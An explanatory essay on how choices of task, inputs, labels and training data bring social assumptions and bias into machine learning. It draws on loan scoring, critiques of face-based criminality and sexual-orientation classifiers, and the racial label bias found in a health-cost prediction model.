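# How social assumptions enter machine learning through its tasks, inputs, outputs and training data

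## What a model that only predicts still takes for granted

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to do a task from examples instead of hand-written rules. Programmers collect past cases and run a learning algorithm, which searches them for patterns and produces a *model*, a formula that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. Lenders, employers and advertisers use such models routinely, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes their spread into pretrial detention, child protection and welfare. People choose what to predict, from which facts and with which records, and any of these choices can bring in a social or ethical assumption. The predictions can still look free of interpretation, because nobody has to supply a theory of why people repay loans or miss court dates.

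Most of the models in question come from supervised learning, which is easiest to follow in a small case. Suppose a bank has a table of 10,000 past loans, one to a row. Three of the rows look like this:

| Loan | Yearly income | Existing debt | Missed payments in past year | Defaulted within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62,000 | $4,000 | 0 | No |
| 2 | $31,000 | $9,000 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | $45,000 | $15,000 | 1 | No |

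Income, debt and missed payments are the *inputs*, or features, which the bank knew when it made the loan. The last column is the *label*, also called the output or target, which the bank wants to predict for new applicants. The rows together are the *training data*. The learning algorithm starts from a formula with adjustable numbers, in the simplest case one weight for each input. It repeatedly computes a prediction for every past loan, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. The formula with its final weights is the model. For a new applicant, the bank enters the three input values and gets back a number, say 0.2, which it reads as a 20% chance of default. To test the model's predictions, the bank keeps perhaps 2,000 of the loans out of training and compares the predictions for those loans with their labels.

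At no point in this procedure does anyone need to know why people default.

### The case for doing without theory

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that predicting outcomes without assuming how nature produces them is a strength. He pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes. Statisticians in what he called the data modeling culture, 98% of them by his estimate, start by guessing the mechanism inside. They might assume that a salary is a weighted sum of a few factors plus random noise, then draw conclusions from the weights. Breiman objected that these conclusions describe the guessed mechanism and may be wrong about nature if the guess is poor. The other 2%, the algorithmic modeling culture, make no such guess and look for any function that predicts well on held-out cases. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, a standard statistical model had a 17.4%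 error rate in predicting who would survive. Breiman's random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reduced it to 12.3%.

He wrote that he was "not against data models per se", and he thought accurate black boxes were a good place to start learning about the mechanism. Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, went further in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that the volume of data had made scientific models unnecessary: "Correlation is enough." His main example was Google, which matched advertisements to web pages without knowing anything about either. He also attributed to Peter Norvig, Google's research director, the remark that one can increasingly succeed without models.

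Norvig, in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, replied that he had never said it and did not believe it, and that Anderson had later told him "I was going for a reaction." Anderson's essay is therefore weak evidence that anyone close to the work held the extreme view. In Norvig's counterexample, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, gets 513 heads, and predicts that the next flip has about an even chance of heads. Even that prediction needs a theory that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin.

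In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, the statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker (2018) asked what would become of science if the extreme view were right. Realism here is the position that scientific theories describe what the world is made of as well as predict what we will observe. The Hookers' standard example is a neural network. The programmer places input values on a first layer of nodes, and the network redistributes them from layer to layer, according to the weights on the connections, until the last layer gives the output. People can interpret the inputs and outputs but generally can't attach any meaning to the layers between. The Hookers call the output a *naked prediction*, one of a set of "numbers stripped of any ontological interpretation", that is, of any account of what the things predicted are or why they behave as they do. The bank's 0.2 is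 naked in this sense because it includes no account of whether defaulters are careless, unlucky or underpaid.

They illustrate how far this could go with an alternative Newton, who fails to find the law of gravity but has a learning machine and good astronomical data. The machine might predict the planets' motions well. If science needs only prediction, this Newton has lost nothing by missing the law, even though a printout of the machine's internal representation of gravity could run to hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that no human could use.

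The Hookers don't accept this. They find the usual arguments for interpretable models, from simplicity or efficiency, surprisingly inconclusive, and rely instead on the inherent value of understanding what there is. Lucas Mentch and Giles Hooker (2021) later put the point more sharply in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, where they judge an impenetrable black box to be of "limited scientific value" even when it predicts well. They also report that adding inputs of pure random noise sometimes makes a model more accurate. An input can therefore improve a model without having anything to do with the outcome in the world, and finding out which inputs are related to the outcome requires asking how the data arose.

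### What people still have to choose

Giles and Cliff Hooker also raise a difficulty with the claim that prediction needs no theory. A person still has to identify a prediction task, choose a competent algorithm, specify the relevant inputs and outputs, and procure adequate data. These activities are not "at present" free of interpretation, so it is possible that machine learning "illegitimately smuggles in interpretive models". The Hookers think the claim is correct about the step from inputs to output, which is the only step it covers. But if someone used a theory of borrowers to choose the table's columns, the prediction still depends on that theory, even if the formula leaves it out.

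The bank's table reflects choices made before training starts, including the choice of task. The bank wants to make a profit and has decided that predicting default will help. Mitchell and colleagues observe that somebody who rejects the goal has no reason to accept a model that achieves it. They also observe that the usual choice between granting and refusing a loan leaves out options such as a longer loan at lower interest, although a person's ability to repay may depend on those terms.

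Someone has to define the label. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the American credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described how the firm scored credit card holders. In his simplified version, the inputs were twelve months of bills and payments, 24 numbers in all, and the label was the absence of severe delinquency over the following six months. There may be good commercial reasons for choosing severe delinquency and six months, but they depend on a view of what a lender should care about. Hoadley placed the firm's engineers squarely in Breiman's algorithmic culture, but he wrote that prior judgement played a part in the design. The engineers forced the score to fall as certain kinds of delinquency rose, and they shrank or enlarged the weight of other inputs to make up for known weaknesses in the data.

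Inputs are often *proxies*, recorded quantities that people use in place of the ones they care about. The bank might care how reliably an applicant has repaid debts, but record the number of bank loans repaid. An applicant who has repaid five loans, four of them to relatives or a neighbourhood savings club, then appears in the table with a 1. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a real problem for immigrant communities, which have historically relied more on informal lending. They add that one applicant can look safer than another with one set of inputs and riskier with a different set. Some choices of input are openly moral. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and this limit is based on how long a society thinks it fair to hold a failure against someone rather than on predictive accuracy.

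Breiman's own consulting work fits the Hookers' worry rather well. In the 1970s he built a model to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into. Standard methods worked poorly on spectra of varying length, so he used a decision tree that chose among 1,500 yes-or-no questions. He designed those questions after researching how chlorine shows up in a spectrum. The tree was right 95% of the time. Breiman rightly counted it as a success for algorithms, but its inputs depended on knowledge of chemistry.

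Accuracy does not determine which model to use, either. With 30 possible inputs there are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting formulas usually predict within 1% of the best one while differing in which inputs matter. A lender might find that one such formula relies on income and another on postcode, and the test data would give it no basis for choosing between them.

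Statisticians have made related complaints about both of Breiman's cultures. David Cox, replying to Breiman in the same issue, preferred to start from a question rather than from data, and suspected that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than poor analysis does. *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures* (2021) calls for more work on what comes before and after the box, including how to use limited resources to collect data. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes the technical choices behind any machine-learning system as value-laden, though philosophers dispute whether this is true of the learning step itself.

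The Hookers bring up social prejudice only in a footnote to their remark about smuggling. They write that data sets exhibit ethical and social biases, such as prejudice against people of colour in the United States and the institutional barriers they face. They ask whether we should let machine learning perpetuate these biases, and answer that people can design a model to avoid them, but only when there is "an independent human decision to do so". They don't argue for the "only", but most of the argument follows from how training works. The algorithm adjusts the weights until predictions match labels. If prejudice helped to produce the labels, then reproducing its effects counts as success, and the bank couldn't detect the problem from the score on the held-back loans, so someone has to raise the objection independently of the training and scoring.

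### Three meanings of bias, and two ways to measure a gap

It helps to separate three things that go by the name of bias, because only some of them are faults.

*Inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that lets an algorithm generalise beyond its data. The bank's table contains borrowers with incomes of $38,000 and $42,000, and an applicant earns $40,000. By itself, the table implies nothing about this applicant. The bank can make a prediction only because it has picked an algorithm that treats nearby cases alike, fits a straight line, or prefers simple formulas. This kind of bias has no moral meaning, and learning is impossible without it. Norvig retells an old artificial intelligence story in which a novice named Sussman wires a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions about tic-tac-toe. His teacher Minsky shuts his eyes, "so that the room will be empty". On Norvig's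 reading, the random wiring still had preconceptions, but Sussman didn't know what they were.

Mitchell and colleagues define *statistical bias* as a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently is. The bank's data has this bias because its 10,000 rows describe only people to whom it lent money. If it turned away another 5,000, nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The bank can extrapolate from the people it accepted, or it can trust its old decisions and assume that everyone it refused would have defaulted. Mitchell and colleagues discuss both strategies for courts deciding whom to release before trial, and they think assumptions like the second are unlikely to hold. The uncounted loans from the savings club create a different kind of mismatch, a measurement error that affects some groups more than others.

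*Social bias* is a pattern that reflects unjust treatment of a group or unjustly disadvantages it. It can remain even when every entry in the table is correct. Suppose employers in the city underpay one group of workers. Their recorded incomes are accurate and they do default more often, so a model that scores them as riskier is making no statistical mistake. More data of the same kind would only confirm the pattern. A statistician has no special authority to decide whether the bank should act on it.

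People often use two measures to check whether a model treats groups alike. Suppose the bank's model gives each person one of two scores, a 10% or a 50% chance of default, and the bank flags everyone who scores 50%. The bank checks the model on 1,000 past borrowers from each of two racial groups. Race is a *protected attribute*, which means the law restricts treating people unequally based on it.

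| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 10% | 800, of whom 80 defaulted | 400, of whom 40 defaulted |
| Scored 50% (flagged) | 200, of whom 100 defaulted | 600, of whom 300 defaulted |
| Repaid in full | 820 | 660 |
| Repaid in full, but flagged | 100 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 45% |

*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. This model is calibrated, since half of those who scored 50% defaulted in each group. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted property whom the model wrongly flags, which here means the share of good borrowers it marks as bad risks. The model flags 100 of 820 good borrowers in group A and 300 of 660 in group B. The rate is higher in group B because recorded default is more common there (34% against 18%), so more of its members get the high score, including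 many who would have repaid.

Mitchell and colleagues associate measures like calibration with the decision-maker, who knows a person's score and has to act on it, and error rates with the people being scored. Even if the model is calibrated, the bank can still turn down a borrower from group B who would have repaid. Both kinds of measure also treat the recorded labels as correct. If the bank wrongly recorded some of group B's late payments as defaults, the model could be perfectly calibrated to those records and still overstate the group's risk of default.

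### Training on everything

Giles and Cliff Hooker mention that some people consider avoiding the problems of choosing data by using "all possible data of all possible kinds" to produce a *universal correlation web*. Instead of deciding that income matters and shoe size doesn't, the bank would put in everything about everyone and let the algorithm find whatever relationships there are. Breiman had already moved in this direction when he argued, against the statistical advice of the time, that adding inputs often helps.

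The Hookers return to the idea when they discuss the risks of prediction without theory. A modeller with no view of what exists has no grounds for excluding any input or for deciding how fine the model's internal distinctions need to be. The modeller can only feed all possible data to an "infinitely internally diverse" algorithm and trust the result. The Hookers think this is out of reach in practice for finite beings who start out ignorant and stay fallible. They suppose it would not work in principle either, but leave the question open.

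No dataset can be complete, because some of the data cannot exist. A bank could lend to every applicant for a year to learn how those it would normally reject repay, but it could not observe how a loan made at 12% interest would have gone at 6%. Language models, which developers train on a large part of the text on the internet, are the closest thing so far to a universal web, but they learn only from what people chose to write down. Even with complete data, an algorithm would need an inductive bias, meaning assumptions about how to generalize from that data. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision systems that learn from images without human labels, acknowledges that learning without assumptions is "neither feasible nor desirable" and asks researchers to state the ones they make.

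Someone then has to use the web of correlations. It would include the correlation between income and default and the one between being refused a loan and losing a home, and the bank would have to choose which to consult before deciding on an application. A complete record of a society would also include its prejudices, accurately measured. Someone would still have to make the independent decision mentioned in the Hookers' footnote.

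## Choosing the task: predicting character from faces

The bank knew that what it wanted to predict existed, since some borrowers do stop paying. Other tasks involve predicting something that may not exist in the form the task requires. Someone who trains a model to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" assumes that criminality is a lasting property of a person and that it shows in the face. Training can't test either assumption, because the algorithm will fit weights to any two sets of photographs, and the finished model will then give an answer for every face.

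Physiognomy is the belief that a person's outward appearance, chiefly the face, reveals their character. It largely fell out of scientific favour after the collapse of Nazi Germany. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) argues that machine learning has brought physiognomy back. Its examples include a 2016 study of convicts and a 2018 study of sexual orientation.

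### Police photographs and company portraits

The computer scientists Wu and Zhang (2016) collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They took the pictures of 1,126 "non-criminals" from the internet. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied photographs of the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face, shrank it, converted it to greyscale and evened out the tones. They then trained four kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart, each time using nine tenths of the photographs for training and the remaining tenth for testing. The best, a neural network designed for images, was right 89.51% of the time, compared with 61% for labelling every man a non-criminal. They later reissued the study with a reply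 to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*.

The researchers had expected the model to fail. They reasoned that if character shows in the face at all, criminals should be among the easiest people to pick out, because being a criminal "requires a host of abnormal (outlier) personal traits". A low score would therefore have counted against physiognomy, and they took the high score as proof that a machine can infer criminality from a face. This reasoning assumes a theory of crime in which criminals must have abnormal personal traits. It also overlooks the possibility that a model could sort the photographs accurately by something other than criminality.

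Several differences between the two sets of photographs could explain the network's accuracy. The police pictures were government-issued portraits, whereas organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. Wu and Zhang added random noise to the images to mask any trace a particular camera might leave. The network's accuracy fell to 77% at the highest noise level, and classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost between two and six percentage points. Camera traces are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But adding noise does not remove differences in facial expression, such as those of men posing for employers who want clients to trust them.

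Facial expression is a more serious alternative explanation. On average, the convicts had a more curved upper lip and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A smile stretches the mouth and widens that angle, and critics suggested that the classifier was mainly detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces, which only looked "somewhat more relaxed". They had controlled for obvious expressions but not for faint ones such as a relaxed or strained look. Their reply concedes most of the objection, since a relaxed look is also an expression.

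Other critics noticed that the non-criminals in the sample pictures wore white collars. Wu and Zhang answered that they had cropped the clothing out, but acknowledged that they had no information about the men's social and economic status. They suspected that accuracy would drop if they could control for it. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees.

The labels themselves may depend on faces. Revista de la Universidad de México's *El tenebroso pasado de los algoritmos* (2020) points out that convictions depend partly on the impressions that police, judges and jurors form of a suspect. A man who looks "criminal" may therefore be more likely to be labelled a criminal, even if he behaves no worse than anyone else. One of Wu and Zhang's own results fits this explanation. They blended the photographs into seven typical faces, and 50 Chinese students judged which ones looked criminal.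 The students' judgements broadly agreed with the labels, as one would expect if students and officials share a stereotype. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have taken convictions at face value. By their description, 330 of the people labelled criminal (45%) were wanted suspects, whose label came from police suspicion rather than a verdict.

As a check, they assigned the labels at random, retrained the classifiers and got 48% accuracy. They concluded that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two groups could explain the original result. The check shows that the real labels are related to something in the pictures, but not what that something is. If every police photograph had carried a small stamp in one corner, shuffling the labels would have broken the link with the stamp too, and accuracy would have fallen in the same way.

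*The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes the accuracies of up to 97% in this literature to *confounding*, in which an extraneous factor varies along with the label, and blames the confounding on inadequate experimental design. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes the same flaw in a George Mason University paper that has since been retracted for lack of ethics approval. That paper's authors acknowledged that the two groups' photographs came from different circumstances.

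### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

In a 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski concluded that a neural network could tell gay people from straight people by their photographs better than human judges. They used 35,326 photographs from an American dating site, all of white people who described themselves as gay or straight. They used an existing face recognition network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a simple regression to predict orientation from those numbers. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81% of the time, and the figure for women was 71%. Human judges did little better than chance. With five photographs of each person, the model's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

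These percentages are easy to misread. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang imagine using the model on 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. The 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men and 53 straight men, although nine of the top ten would be gay. Wu and Zhang made a similar calculation for their own classifier, assuming that 0.36% of people are criminals and that the classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Under those assumptions, a man it flags has only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

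Wang and Kosinski attributed their result partly to physical differences. The gay men in the sample tended to have narrower jaws and larger foreheads than the straight men, and the lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone exposure in the womb shapes both the face and later sexual attraction. In their preprint, they described the results as "strong support" for the theory, but they softened this to "consistent with" in the published version.

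Gay and straight users posted on the same site, so a difference in photo source can't explain the result here. But they chose and posed for their own pictures. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, noticed that the average straight woman in the composite faces seemed to be wearing eyeshadow. Kosinski and Wang themselves report such differences, for example that lesbians used less eye makeup and that straight men and lesbians tended to wear baseball caps. According to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, the three critics also found that answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about personal presentation could predict orientation almost as well as the model.

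Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. This is their best evidence that grooming doesn't explain all of the accuracy, but an outline changes with the camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the jaw look larger and the forehead smaller. Andrews and colleagues report that head tilt and camera angle were the strongest signal. The model also did about as well on a separate sample of Facebook pictures, but people choose those too.

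Sandelson (2018) objected that Wang and Kosinski never defined sexual orientation and treated it as something fixed that a computer could expose even in somebody who was hiding it. The dating site's labels record what people openly stated while looking for a partner. The model might work on a man who conceals that he is gay if it relies on bone structure, but might not if it relies on how openly gay men present themselves. The training data can't show which is true because they contain only people who had stated an orientation. Kosinski and Wang also excluded bisexual people, and they argue that correcting any mislabelled cases would probably raise accuracy. That is plausible for slips and lies, but it assumes that everyone has one of two correct labels. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more generally that this kind of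 precision removes the context from something social.

Most of these criticisms do not undermine the privacy warning, which Kosinski and Wang call the study's core message. They point out that software that detects sexual orientation from grooming is still a threat, because people make many grooming choices unconsciously.

### Why a high score doesn't decide

A model can be accurate without having found a real link between faces and criminality. Suppose 85% of the men in company portraits look relaxed, but only 15% of the men in police photographs do. A model that labels every tense face criminal will be right 85% of the time, both in training and on photographs held back for testing, because all the photographs come from the same two sources. If one photographer then took new pictures of both groups under the same instructions, and half the men in each group looked relaxed, the same model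 would be right 50% of the time.

The theory that criminals have distinctive faces and the theory that company photographers put people at ease both predict a high score on the new pictures, so the score gives no reason to prefer either theory. Another 10,000 photographs from the same sources wouldn't either. Testing under new conditions is more informative. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed strangers' social class. They were right about 57% of the time with dating-site pictures, but only 51.5% with standardised ones.

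In a 2024 study of political orientation, Kosinski, Wang and Poruz Khambatta controlled for grooming and expression and told the participants, who were students, how to hold their heads. The correlation between predicted and actual orientation was 0.22, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in orientation. Andrews and colleagues suspect that even this correlation reflects posture. The liberals' composite face had a smaller chin and lower-set lips and nose, as happens when the head tips forward. They recommend that future participants bite on a bar that holds the head still. Their explanation is simpler than a biological link between jaws and politics, but they inferred it from the published images and did not test it.

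### The charge of physiognomy

Andrews and colleagues don't deny that the models were accurate or that they generalised to new photographs. They argue that all data contain regularities, some from the world and some from how people collected and labelled the data, and that an accurate model has merely found some of them. In supervised learning, the model predicts the labeller's judgement. No signal of criminality exists apart from such judgements, because people decide what counts as a crime and who has committed one. Andrews and colleagues think the theory-free ideal, their name for the belief that less theory makes for more objectivity, helped researchers to overlook this.

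They find physiognomy in the next step, which infers from a classifier's accuracy that face and character share a biological cause. In their view, only evidence of the biological mechanism itself could support this inference. That seems about right for the claim about hormones, but standardised photographs could answer the narrower question of whether makeup explains a result, without such evidence.

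Their charge of circularity is weaker as they state it. Wang and Kosinski measured how feminine each face was and found gay men's faces more feminine than straight men's. Andrews and colleagues object that this measure was derived from the same measures as the original classification, so any model able to separate gay from straight faces would guarantee the finding. But they also report that the femininity score came from an additional network, which Wang and Kosinski trained to tell women from men. A model could separate gay from straight men by their earrings or glasses, say, without one group scoring as more feminine. A stronger charge of circularity is that the preprint uses the classifier's success to support the hormone theory, while the *Author Note* uses agreement with the hormone theory to support the classifier, and these can't both count as independent evidence.

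The researchers' replies predate the 2024 paper and answer earlier critics who made similar charges. Wu and Zhang regretted using the word "physiognomy", opposed any practical use of their method and insisted that machine learning is neutral. They argued that it could even help correct human prejudice if it were trained on verdicts that were not influenced by defendants' appearance. But the quality of the verdicts was the point in dispute. They also wrote that their only motive was to learn whether a machine could acquire humanlike first impressions of strangers. The natural labels for that task would be strangers' ratings of the faces, but they had used police and court records.

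Kosinski and Wang accept that physiognomy rested on superstition and racist pseudo-theories, but they maintain that some of its claims may have been right by accident. They think its main claim, that the face displays character to some extent, is supported by modern studies in which people guess traits slightly better than chance. Where those studies used self-chosen photographs, the objections about presentation apply to them too. Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, also accepts that such correlations are real but disputes the conclusions people draw from them. He doubts that removing biases from the training data would solve the problem.

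### Personality and pay

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a more recent study by the finance researchers Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), has a much larger sample and more careful controls. It estimates the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,909 graduates of American business schools from their LinkedIn photographs. The scores came from a network that another team had trained on volunteers' photographs and their answers to a personality questionnaire. In that team's validation sample, the correlations between photo scores and questionnaire scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, so the two shared between 2% and 13% of their variation.

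Guenzel and colleagues then asked whether the photo scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict career outcomes. For each outcome, they combined the five scores into a measure of "desirable" personality, weighting each trait by how well it predicted that outcome. They then compared the top fifth of graduates on this measure with the bottom fifth.

| Advantage of the top fifth over the bottom fifth | Men | Women |
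|---|---|---|
| Places higher in the business school ranking, with controls | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| First pay after graduation, before controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| First pay, with controls including school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| First pay, also controlling for type of job | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The controls included race, age, attractiveness, smiling, glasses, blurriness and signs of photo editing. For comparison, the pay gap between Black and White graduates in the same data was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The photo scores also matched those from school directory pictures taken on average eight years earlier, so a passing expression is unlikely to explain them. In a later version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) add that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits inferred from their photos, and earn more when those traits fit the job.

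Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the data, estimates salaries from facts such as job title, employer, location and seniority rather than observing them. The pay results therefore reflect which jobs people get, and can't show that one graduate earns more than a colleague in an identical post.

Guenzel and colleagues also leave it to other researchers to explain why the scores predict anything. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the psychologist Alexander Todorov describes research in which competent-looking chief executives got higher pay without necessarily doing better work, and trustworthy-looking borrowers got cheaper loans. Employers might likewise favour certain faces regardless of personality, and controlling for attractiveness would not remove a preference for faces that look competent. To support the view that the scores reflect personality,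 Guenzel and colleagues note that their pattern partly matches earlier survey research, which links conscientiousness with better schools, for instance, and extraversion with higher pay.

They acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, and say they are not advocating the use of such scores in hiring, which they call statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". They also worry about people who succeed in changing their personalities. These people's faces stay the same, so the score would no longer measure their personality, and they may get no credit for the change.

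### The correlation and its name

A correlation between faces and a label can exist even if the label does not measure the trait named in the task. Accuracy on held-back data is evidence of a correlation, and so are replications. Kosinski and Wang cite two replications by research teams who collected their own data. All three studies have reasonable evidence of a correlation, although Wu and Zhang's might disappear if a different photographer took the pictures.

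To justify the name they give a property, researchers have to define it before they look for it, measure it in a way that doesn't depend on the photograph, and check that the score still follows the property when expression, class and pose vary. Psychologists call this *construct validity*, and Andrews and colleagues found it missing from every study they examined. The problem is worse in some studies than in others. "Criminal" is a poor description of a man whom the police want to question. Most people who call themselves gay on a dating site can fairly be described as gay, and the main doubt in that case is whether the model detects this from the face or from how people present themselves.

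The personality scores are an intermediate case. Suppose two graduates answer the questionnaire identically but get different scores from their photographs. An employer who prefers the graduate with the higher score is choosing by something in the picture that the questionnaire doesn't measure, even if the score is labelled "conscientiousness".

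## Choosing the output: health costs as a measure of illness

Some patients are sicker than others, but an insurance database has no column for illness, so anyone building a model to predict it has to choose a proxy. Even when the proxy is recorded accurately, it can reflect illness less well for one group than for another. *Label bias* is a gap between a label and what it stands for that differs from group to group. The best-known case is a commercial model that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced the model's racial bias to its label, the cost of a patient's care.

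### The care programme

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments for patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, and a health system would ideally give them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, because it means comparing how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems usually assume instead that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the task becomes predicting need. By industry estimates, tools built for this task score about 200 million Americans a year.

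Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores that one such tool had given to patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

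The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The manufacturer left race out, although some other medical formulas include it. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

### Calibrated for cost, not for illness

The model was well calibrated for its label, health costs, with almost no difference between Black and White patients. Black patients with the median score went on to have average costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients with that score. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

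The researchers also had the patients' health records, so they could repeat the check using illness instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions depends on what doctors have diagnosed, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, which the researchers associate with a 7.6% difference in mortality.

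The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients had lower health costs at the same level of illness. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Among people with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more of their spending went to emergency care and dialysis.

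Lack of insurance can't explain this, since everyone had it. The researchers suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and child care, and that Black patients' distrust of medicine and doctors' attitudes towards them also matter. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Their data can't show how much each cause contributes.

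An invented example shows how this can keep a patient out of the programme. Ann, who is White, and Beth, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Ann sees a kidney specialist every few months, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth has no car and loses pay when she leaves work, so she skips the specialist, and her care costs $10,200. Their claims from the previous year show the same pattern. The model, which does not use race as an input, therefore predicts $12,000 for Ann and $10,200 for Beth, and both predictions are correct. If the programme's cut-off is equivalent to $11,000, Ann gets a place and Beth does not. Beth's lower cost has been mistaken for a sign that she is less ill. According to Chicago Booth, a Black patient who generates $5,000 in costs is, on average, sicker than a White patient who generates the same amount.

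### The simulated programme

Comparing average scores would have hidden the problem, because Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Black patients had slightly higher scores, and they made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile but only 11.9% of the sample. Someone who saw only these score figures might have concluded that the model favoured them.

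To estimate how many places Black patients had lost to the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without it. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

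The increase to 46.5% came from swaps that only replaced White patients with Black ones and relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. The researchers tested a change of label in a separate experiment, and the increase was smaller. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, wrongly attributes the larger increase to correcting the model's target.

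### One method, three labels

In that experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active that year. For each model, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile and calculated their share of all the costs and illness in the test data.

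| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that the three models had similar predictive performance. All three found patients who were both expensive and ill, and the researchers thought a developer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the Black share of the top group was almost twice as high in the chronic-conditions model as in the total-cost model. The other differences also matter, since the chronic-conditions model's top group accounted for about 40% more illness than the total-cost model's.

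Each model was also the best of the three at predicting the label it was trained to predict. A developer therefore can't use accuracy to choose between them without first choosing a label.

### The doctors and the manufacturer

Doctors could correct the scores, because they decided whether to enrol most of the referred patients, though enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as where a patient's doctor practised. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If it had instead picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the Black share would have been 18.3%. The researchers conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but by their own statistical test a difference of this size could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Enrolling the same number of patients, but choosing those with the worst health predicted by the chronic-conditions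 model, would have raised the Black share to 29.2%. Those patients would have had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients actually enrolled.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. In this dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

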